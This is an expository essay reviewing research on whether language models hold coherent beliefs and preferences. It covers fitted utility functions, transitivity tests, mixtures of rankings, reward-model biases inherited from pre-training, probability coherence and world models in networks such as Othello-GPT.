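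The test is strict because a single small dip makes a curve fail. Most of the curves follow an orderly trend, and the best-fitting curve without reversals explains 93% of their variation. However, the test also passes flat curves. The average curves for Claude Opus 4.6 were nearly flat, and with reasoning only 58% of its individual curves showed a statistically reliable rise. Some of its high score therefore comes from giving the same answer at every step. That is coherent if the other statement is much better or worse than everything on the ladder, but it is little evidence of how the model chooses between close alternatives.

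Without reasoning, the models passed least often on personal freedom (38%) and religion (40%) and most often on the survival of people and other species (68%). Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. This explanation would fit the thesis, but the final set contained only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species, so the pattern may have more to do with those eight ladders than with the subjects.

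### The same investments in a different layout

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investments, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). They point out that the usual rule for turning a language model's internal scores into token probabilities is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of choice with random utility, with the scores for the labels "A" and "B" as the utilities. A language model therefore automatically has a utility function within a single prompt. Testing is needed to show whether the same function explains its choices when the prompt changes.

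They fitted the utility function μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures caution. All 12 models had a positive β, ranging from about 0.0031 to 0.0114. Suppose one investment has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another has 14% and 35%. For the least cautious model, the utilities are 8.45 and 9.59, so it should choose the riskier investment. For the most cautious, they are 4.30 and −2.20, so it should choose the safer one.

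After Buchanan and Foster corrected for the order of the options, between 0.857 and 1.000 of each model's triples satisfied transitivity. Every model also favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk whenever one was available. The models did much worse when two options were identical. Equal treatment would score 1, but nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1 because they put nearly all their probability on one label, a bias that is harmless when the investments are the same.

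Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than the other two had more serious effects. The extra option gives no information about the first two, so the odds of choosing one over the other should stay the same. The models scored from 0.12 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 means no change. A score of 0.30, GPT-4o's average, would mean in a single comparison that the odds had changed by a factor of about 5.7. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's order of preference is fairly stable but its strength of preference is not, so the layout changes its choice mainly when two options are close. This is still a fault under the definition of practical coherence, though a smaller one than having different goals in different contexts.

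### Working for a preferred outcome

An agent with goals should work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models do this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities for seven assistant models on four subjects: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and public policies. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject.

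The same models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for.

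| Comparison | First entry's share of wins |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. Telling the models to try hard produced a clear improvement in 25 of the 28, so the models could do better and the judges could recognise better work.

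The harmful outcomes show that a stated consequence can affect a model's work. But Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that post-training had probably taught models to oppose, so the effect may have little to do with the fitted utilities. The main result doesn't show that the rankings are inconsistent. A conscientious translator might do equally good work for two charities while strongly preferring one, and a model may give little weight to an imaginary sponsor. But the result does weaken the inference from "a utility function predicts this model's answers" to "this model pursues what it ranks highly". To pursue what it ranks highly, a model would also need something like instrumentality, the habit of doing one thing for the sake of a later result.

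### One good fit and many contexts

In their main experiment, Mazeika and colleagues varied the outcomes and their order, but the prompt never gave the model a character to play. Suppose a model has stored the rankings of the swimmers, hikers and diners from the earlier example. If the prompt leads it to write as a diner, it will answer every holiday question from the diners' ranking, and one utility function will fit its answers perfectly. If the prompt leads it to write as a hiker, a different function will fit just as well. A model with a conditional mixture of preferences can therefore pass the test as long as the context stays the same.

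In another part of the same work, Mazeika and colleagues mapped the politics of language models by having Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant, simulate the preferences of more than 30 political figures and parties across 150 policy proposals. The resulting utilities divided clearly into left and right. One network had produced many sets of utilities, depending on whom it was imitating. It is unsurprising that an assistant can imitate a politician when instructed to, but a test with a single context would miss this kind of variation.

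Averaging over contexts creates a different problem. Suppose a model ranks four holidays differently depending on the language of the question.

| Language of the question | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| English | Mountains, beach, city, home |
| French | Beach, city, mountains, home |
| German | Beach, mountains, home, city |
| Average of all three | Beach, mountains, city, home |

The average ranking is consistent, and a utility function based on it correctly predicts which option wins each of the six pairs overall. But the model does not follow that ranking in any individual language. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found the same effect when they asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. They used 12 sets of questions, with six levels of severity and two orders of presentation. Four of the models had a consistent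 ranking when averaged over all 12 sets, but for three of those four, the average ranking did not match the model's choices in any individual set.

This doesn't explain away the original result. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options, and their larger models were decisive. A model that chooses one outcome nearly 100% of the time overall must choose it in both orders, so averaging can hide little disagreement between them. The objection applies more strongly to differences between characters, which they did not average over or use to test the fit.

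Overall accuracy also depends on which outcomes are compared. Ajayi and colleagues count 17 separate gifts of money in the original list, from $1 to $100 million. Almost everyone prefers more money to less, so a model that copied the majority would rank all 17 correctly and never form a cycle among them. The list also contains outcomes that divide people, such as a national voter ID law in the United States. A high overall accuracy combines the easy comparisons with the disputed ones, and only the disputed ones matter for the thesis.

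### Base models that pick the first option

Testing base models this way would show more directly what prediction produces, but base models often can't take these tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They first tested three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, by checking which option number each gave the highest probability. In every set of questions, each model favored the first option at least 94.9% of the time.

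Liu and colleagues rightly decline to interpret these answers as preferences, because the base models had not learned to respond with an option's number. If we put such a model through Mazeika and colleagues' procedure, averaging over both orders would give close to 50% for every pair, so all the outcomes would receive roughly equal utilities. Someone might mistake that for indifference, or for a balanced mixture of opposing preferences, when the model had failed to follow the format.

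Ajayi and colleagues tested one base model on their ladders. Only 10.1% of the curves for GLM-4.5's base version passed, compared with 79.5% for its assistant version without reasoning. This gap may mean that orderly preferences come from post-training, but it is weak evidence until someone resolves an inconsistency in how the paper explains the failures. An appendix describes the base model's trend as strong but in the wrong direction, while the main results count 87.4% of its curves as rising. Ajayi and colleagues also scored the base model by its probabilities instead of its written answers, which may turn tiny dips into failures.

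Even if base models answered neatly, a harder problem would remain, because a base model asked "Which would you prefer?" has to predict the answer of an unknown writer. Researchers could teach it the format by putting a few answered questions in the prompt, but those answers would also be clues about the writer. If the writer chose the beach in one answer, the model should predict that later answers will also come from someone who likes swimming. There may be no neutral way to ask what the model itself prefers. Researchers could instead write prompts that suggest many different writers, and check whether utilities fitted to one writer's choices predict the others' choices. The coin-flip test by Marks and colleagues avoids the format problem because the model only has to predict heads or tails. The base model showed no consistent preference in that test.

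Later training can create orderly preferences. Liu and colleagues trained their base models on survey answers, varying each of the two groups' share of the opinions from 0% to 100%. The first stage was still next-token prediction, but on questions paired with answers. After this stage alone, among answers that matched one of the two groups, the share matching the Democrats ranged from 0% to 99% across versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Opinions also shifted in the same direction, though by less, on questions that the training had not covered, so the models seem to have inferred what kind of person was answering instead of just memorising the answers. Buchanan and Foster trained an assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen levels of caution about investments, and its later choices closely matched both. A consistent ranking in an assistant is therefore weak evidence that the ranking came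 from pre-training.

### Leanings left by pre-training

However, post-training starts with a model that pretraining has already shaped. Developers use reward models to score possible responses so that they can train an assistant towards the ones people like. They usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model on human judgements. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma.

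One study used 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how highly each reward model ranked certain words as answers. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. In one pair that the same developer built with the same human judgements, the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma-based one favoured variations of "Love".

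To find the source, the researchers examined the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma base models gave to 82 nouns after the same questions. The two families differed in the same way. Comparing the probabilities of ordinary words avoids the problem with option numbers. The result is some of the best available evidence that pre-training leaves a measurable leaning before anyone trains the model to be an assistant.

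The leaning was also hard to remove. Christian and colleagues built new reward models from the assistant versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings for both. The difference narrowed early in training and then stayed roughly constant. It took about 100,000 human comparisons to mostly eliminate it, and that still did not close the gap between either family and reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen. Because these experiments started from assistants, they don't isolate how durable the effect of pre-training is, but they do show that two models trained on the same human comparisons can still rank values differently.

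These results seem to conflict with the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that larger models have more similar utilities. When Christian and colleagues compared assistant versions of different sizes, the gap between Llama and Gemma over "Freedom" and "Love" mostly grew with size. Both findings could be true, since models may agree more about money, deaths and policies as they grow while differing about which word best answers a vague question.

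A model can have a stable leaning without having a single utility function. Suppose one model is trained on a corpus written mostly by swimmers and another on a corpus written mostly by hikers. When the text gives no information about the writer, the first model will favour the beach and the second the mountains. Both may still store each group's ranking and use the right one when the text identifies the writer. The difference between Llama and Gemma could likewise be a difference in the weights of a conditional mixture, and post-training would then start from that mixture.

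Christian and colleagues did not vary the character giving the answer, so their results can't distinguish this possibility from a value that all of a model's characters share. If Llama leaned towards freedom when writing as a monk, a soldier and a devoted grandmother, even after allowing for what such people usually say, that would be evidence that its characters share a scale of better and worse. If the leaning disappeared once the text made clear who was speaking, it would be a default guess about the writer.

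## Facts and moral choices put to the same tests

The thesis compares beliefs with goals, but most of the evidence so far bears on only one of the two. Probe scores for beliefs and fitted utilities for preferences are also not on the same scale. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked the same seven models questions of fact and value in the same form and analysed all the answers the same way. The models' moral choices were less consistent than their answers about simple facts, but the difference was smaller and more irregular than the thesis suggests.

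### Cities, isotopes, jokes and a runaway car

Each of the four tasks has 50 items, and the model must choose between two at a time. Two tasks have right answers. In one, the model decides which of two American cities has more people, and in the other, which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life (the time in which half of a sample decays). In the remaining two tasks, the model decides which of two jokes is funnier, or which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about self-driving cars. The people in its dilemmas differ in age, sex, profession and status, and in whether they are crossing the road legally.

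Chawla and colleagues asked about all 1,225 pairs in each task repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels. They asked each question separately, without the model's earlier answers in the context. For each pair, they calculated a percentage, such as how often the model chose Denver over Detroit as the bigger city. All seven models have had post-training, so the experiment compares facts and values in finished assistants and gives only weak evidence about what training on prediction produces.

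### Ruling out a single noisy ranking

A model with one ranking may still contradict itself now and then, as a judge at a cake competition might if two cakes are nearly as good as each other. But this kind of noise leaves a pattern. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. On a single scale, A is further from C than B is, so the model should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. In general, whenever the first two percentages are at least 50%,

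p(A over C) ≥ max(p(A over B), p(B over C)).

This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by average win rate and, for every set of three, measured how far the third percentage fell short of what the condition requires.

Any finite set of answers will show some shortfall by chance. To find out how much, the researchers fitted the curve that best predicts how often one item beats another from the gap between their overall averages, requiring only that the curve never falls as the gap grows. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from that curve. The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task, and they were still larger when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than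 an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The test assumes equal noise for every item, but the utility functions in *Utility Engineering* give each outcome its own variance. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise is four times as large in any comparison that involves the third. The formula predicts 84% for the first over the second, 60% for the second over the third, and 69% for the first over the third. These probabilities break the condition even though the outcomes have a single ranking. A complete cycle like the one about the athlete is stronger evidence of incoherence, because no utility function of this kind can produce it.

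The experiment's best support for the thesis is the size of the excess. In all seven models, the excess was larger for moral choices than for city populations, averaging 6.3 percentage points compared with 2.3. For Qwen 3.6 35B, it was 8.6 points for moral choices and 0.02 for city populations. A second measure also showed more inconsistency for moral choices in every model except Qwen 2.5 14B.

Half-lives complicate this result. They are as factual as populations, but their average excess for the six models with reported figures was 4.1 points, more than the 2.7 for jokes. Difficulty may explain much of the pattern. A model that has learned that New York is bigger than Denver will give that answer nearly every time, so it will rarely contradict itself, but hardly any text compares the half-lives of two obscure isotopes.

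### Counting the rankings

Chawla and colleagues suggest that the contradictions arise in the same way as the cycle among swimmers, hikers and diners, with several orderly rankings behind one set of answers. They call this picture a "parliament of thoughts". In their statistical model, the language model first draws one of several rankings at random and then answers from it. Each ranking k gives every item i a score θ(i,k). If ranking k is in use, the probability of choosing item i over item j is

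p(i over j | k) = α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + exp(θ(j,k) − θ(i,k))).

Here α(k) is the share of answers that amount to a coin toss, which language models often give when they avoid choosing. The overall probability is the sum of these values over all rankings, each weighted by π(k).

Suppose one ranking has a weight of 60% and places a doctor 2 points above a child, while another has a weight of 40% and places the doctor 1 point below. If a tenth of the answers are coin tosses, the model picks the doctor 84% of the time under the first ranking and 29% under the second. Overall, it picks the doctor 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.29 = 62% of the time, which doesn't match the rate under either ranking.

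The researchers allowed up to five rankings and summarised their weights as an effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ π(k) log π(k)). This number is 1 when one ranking has all the weight and 3 when three rankings share it equally. They also applied the method to human answers from the Moral Machine and found three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which give an effective number of 2.6.

| Model | Moral choices | Half-lives | City populations | Jokes |
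|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 1.6* |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.5* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Average | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

An asterisk marks a fit that converged poorly, meaning that repeated runs of the fitting procedure did not reliably reach the same answer. Without those four fits, the average for half-lives is slightly below the average for populations, and the order of the averages is otherwise unchanged.

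Moral choices about whom to sacrifice have the highest average number of rankings, but only about half a ranking more than city populations. Four models have more rankings for moral choices than for populations, Gemma 4 31B has one for each, and the other two have fewer. One of those two, OLMo 3 7B, has twice as many for populations as for moral choices. Jokes have the lowest average, although people's tastes in humour surely differ more than their beliefs about city populations.

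### Plural values or muddled facts

Chawla and colleagues attribute the extra rankings in value tasks to a plurality of coherent outlooks, and those in factual tasks to "structured confusion", meaning persistent mistakes about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, places Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings, nearly level with New York, and 41st in the ranking with the most weight. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. Qwen 2.5 14B makes similar mistakes about Louisville.

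The human answers to the moral dilemmas fit the first explanation fairly well. The largest component ranks children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The second largest is nearly the reverse, with doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking that resembles the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The two rankings in Gemma 3 12B are harder to describe as outlooks, and could be called confusion as easily as pluralism. Neither matches the main human components, and one ranks a pregnant woman high but a child in a pushchair low.

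The formula does not distinguish a coherent outlook from a muddled one, so people have to make that distinction when they interpret the rankings. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent check on the rankings, and suggest looking at the models' written reasoning or activations. The effective number of rankings depends only on their weights, so two rankings that differ only about Denver count as much as two opposed moral codes. If the factual rankings mostly agree with each other and the moral ones don't, the true contrast between facts and moral choices is greater than the averages suggest. Measuring the distance between rankings would show whether this is so.

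The highest counts are the least certain. When the researchers created artificial data with known rankings, their method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, and four of the figures in the table are above four. They also tested whether the mixture could predict pairs they had left out of the fitting. It did clearly better than a single ranking on moral choices and half-lives, but little or no better on populations and jokes. They describe the fits for the last two as close to a single ranking, which is hard to reconcile with averages of 2.3 and 2.0. Some of OLMo's rankings of cities may therefore be artifacts of the fit. That would help the thesis, but the gain on half-lives would still count against it.

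A low count isn't proof of coherence either. Gemma 4 31B failed the first test on moral choices, so no single ranking with equal noise fits its answers, yet the mixture assigned it only one ranking. Its contradictions must come from something other than competing rankings, perhaps from comparing people by age in one pair and by profession in the next. A single ranking can also be a sign of ignorance. Chawla and colleagues suspect that the three models with one ranking of half-lives had learned too little about them to produce conflicting rankings.

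The comparison is fairest for the three models that have about one ranking of city populations, since confusion about cities is not inflating their results. On moral choices, Qwen 3.6 35B has 2.9 rankings, Gemma 3 12B has 1.9 and Gemma 4 31B has 1.0. The Qwen and Gemma 3 results fit the thesis, and post-training could have unified Gemma 4's values. But three models is a very small sample, and writers disagree far less about the populations of large cities than about who should die in a car accident.

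The experiment also doesn't show whether context selects the ranking. If the model is a conditional mixture and it protects children in one dilemma, it should keep protecting them for the rest of the conversation. The experiment couldn't test this because each question went to the model separately. The same percentages could come from a model that keeps one outlook for a whole conversation or from one that changes outlook with every question.

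### Probabilities and decisions

Rankings are an awkward way to study beliefs, because beliefs also vary in strength. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared the probabilities that models state with the decisions they make. They described patients to GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout, and asked for the probability of an illness. In a separate conversation, each model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The four medical problems were heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children.

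Most tests of this kind have to assume something about what the decision-maker wants, but Yamin and colleagues found two conditions that don't. The first is that a stated probability should reflect all the information about the outcome that the model uses in its decision. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it only in the first group. If more of the first group turn out to be ill, the model's diagnoses used information that the 30% left out. The second condition is that, as the stated probability rises, the model should shift towards actions that are more worthwhile if the patient is ill. If both conditions hold, some nearly rational decision-maker who sincerely held those probabilities could have made the same decisions.

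All 16 combinations of model and medical problem failed the first condition. The failures were mostly small. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. A model can fail without having conflicting beliefs, for example if it acts on estimates of 27% and 33% but reports both as 30%. Nine combinations clearly passed the second condition, six were compatible with it, and one failed.

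Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. Suppose a model gives a patient a 40% chance of high blood sugar, and a diabetes risk of 50% with high blood sugar and 10% without it. The patient's overall risk of diabetes must then be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26%. The models' probabilities were usually much less consistent than those of a simple statistical program trained on the real data. No model did best throughout, and models that did well on the decision tests did not always do well on this one. A model's probabilities can therefore guide its decisions quite reliably without being consistent with one another.

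Smolin and Wilder studied this question with their method of presenting one uncertain case to a model in many forms. They used 16 kinds of question about kidney disease, the identity of the secret werewolf in a party game, and the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well. The predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much less accurate for weaker models, which also had a higher threshold for acting when the same decision was presented as a bet. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

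Smolin and Wilder also tried describing each case with two hidden numbers instead of one, which is roughly like adding a second ranking, but this did not improve the predictions. Their results are better evidence for unified beliefs than the city rankings are, because the tests cover probabilities, bets and decisions, and the inferred belief could predict answers to a type of question not used in the fitting. However, they have no parallel result for values, so their study can't show that beliefs are more unified than goals.

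A model's probability for a case can also change with the reasoning that precedes it. Smolin and Wilder used two models of different ability, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to generate five separate passages of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half the variation in the answers depended on which passage preceded them, even though the facts of the case stayed the same. A person who thinks a problem through twice may also reach two conclusions, but the result means that some of what the tests measure comes from the particular conversation and not from the model.

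### Bets and linked questions

Earlier work found less consistency. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions*, Pal and colleagues (2025) gave models a betting market and found that they often bet against the outcome they considered more likely. The models were also moderately inconsistent in how they responded when a user challenged their answers. Accurate models and well-calibrated ones had the same problems. (A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the statements it calls 70% likely are true.) Smolin and Wilder tested newer models, which may partly explain why they found more consistency.

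Calibration is a poor guide to coherence. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out that a model that is right 60% of the time can achieve perfect calibration by reporting 60% for every answer. It would then report 60% for each of two answers that can't both be right, although their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. The researchers therefore designed tests, called CoherenceBench in one version of the work, that check whether a model's confidence follows the rules of probability.

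The researchers mainly studied a reasoning model from the Qwen family. When it stated its confidence in words, it was nearly always close to certain. This made it look consistent on several tests, but only trivially, because if every probability is 1, the product of any two is also 1. The researchers got more varied figures by sampling 16 answers to each question and treating the share that agreed as the model's confidence.

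One test uses two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of this film born?" Matta and colleagues compared the model's confidence on the whole question with its confidence on the second step alone, after it had been given the director's name. The second step should be easier, but on 31% of the questions the model was more confident about the whole question. They treat these cases as violations of the rules of probability.

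That conclusion is too strong, because the 31% mixes real incoherence with ordinary mistakes, and the published figures do not separate them. Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to a famous director having made the film, and is confident about where that director was born. It will then be confident about the whole question. If it is told that the director was someone obscure, it should become less confident about the birthplace. Its probabilities were coherent, even though it was wrong about the film. The test counts this drop in confidence as a violation because it assumes that being right about the whole question guarantees being right about the second step, which holds only if the named director made the film.

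Rewording a question tests more directly whether context affects belief. The model's confidence differed by 0.16 on average between two wordings of a question about the same fact. Chance accounts for some of that difference, since a model that gives its most common answer 70% of the time under both wordings would show an average difference of about 0.13 between two samples of 16. But across six models, the differences between wordings grew as the researchers increased the sample from 4 answers to 16, whereas differences due to chance should have shrunk.

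*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes models answering the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with nothing changing between rounds except their own earlier output. A coherent forecaster can't expect its probabilities to move in a particular direction, because it would already have accounted for any foreseeable change. The models' probabilities, however, drifted in the early rounds.

Some of this incoherence may come directly from the training text. Zhu and Griffiths found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that models' judgements break the rules of probability in systematic ways that resemble human errors. Log loss rewards a model for reproducing such errors, as it does with mistaken capitals.

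Developers can train against incoherence directly. Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, penalised a model whenever its answers allowed a Dutch book. This improved coherence more than training the model to report accurate confidence did, including on kinds of question that the training had not covered. The improvement suggests that the model's existing training had left a good deal of incoherence.

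### Networks trained only to predict

Almost all of these results come from assistants. One exception is *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), which tests whether models accept what follows logically from their own answers. The base Mistral models did about as well as the versions trained to follow instructions, and larger models did somewhat better. At least on these multiple-choice questions, the coherence seems to come from pre-training.

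Artificial corpora make it easier to see what prediction contributes, because researchers know everything in them. Andreas generated 10,000 short encyclopedia articles by simulated authors with conflicting beliefs and trained a small network to predict them. The articles the network then produced contradicted one another, but each tended to be consistent with the beliefs of one kind of author. The corpus had no documents, such as diaries or ferry timetables, that could have shown which authors were right, so the result does not show what a network would do with such evidence.

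In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) found that networks can form inconsistent beliefs even when each text they are trained on is consistent. They invented a language with 200 names and two relations, which work like "less than" and "greater than", and trained networks to fill in missing words in its texts. The networks ended up with degrees of belief that broke the rules of the language, for example by violating transitivity. Betz and Richardson mention one possible cause, the same voting paradox that produced the holidaymakers' cycle. If that is the cause, the mechanism behind circular preferences can also operate on beliefs.

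The researchers then had the networks write their own texts and trained them on the results. The networks' beliefs gradually became more coherent, and the networks got better at updating related beliefs when given new evidence. This second stage still trained them by prediction, with no bookmaker and no reward for right answers. Predicting other people's consistent texts had not been enough, but predicting its own output gave each network a way to make its beliefs consistent with one another. Ordinary pre-training doesn't include this stage.

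The board game Othello offered more encouraging evidence that prediction can produce a unified model of a situation. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The network was given neither a board nor the rules, but probes could read the state of the board from its activations. When the researchers edited the activations to change the colour of a disc, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. It was evidently using something like a board to make its predictions.

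Two years later, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for New York taxi journeys. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map those predictions implied, it contained streets that could not exist, and the networks often failed when a detour took them off the expected route. Networks trained on random routes recovered the map much better than those trained on efficient ones. Efficient routes seldom show what happens after a wrong turn, so a network can predict them well even if its map is wrong nearly everywhere else.

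In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues applied a different test to a network that predicts the paths of planets. They reasoned that how a system generalizes from a small amount of new information reveals its picture of the world. In Newton's mechanics, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that had learned this law from orbits should need only a few examples of forces to predict the rest correctly.

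The network predicted orbits very accurately, but its predictions of forces did not follow Newton's law. The best formula the researchers found to describe those predictions made no physical sense. In their wider experiments, networks that did better on this kind of test also adapted better to new tasks that depended on the same underlying model, so failing such tests has practical consequences.

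This is a problem for the half of the thesis about beliefs. The planetary data is consistent and none of it is false, so conflicting sources can't explain the failure. Log loss rewarded the network for predicting a planet's next position, and a collection of local shortcuts evidently worked almost as well as one law. None of its predictions required it to state the force. Predicting ordinary text requires more, because people write about forces, masses and orbits in the same books, and a model that has to predict all of them benefits more from connecting them. How much it benefits probably depends on how often the text connects them, which is also why a model might have one stable ranking of large cities but four different rankings of obscure isotopes.
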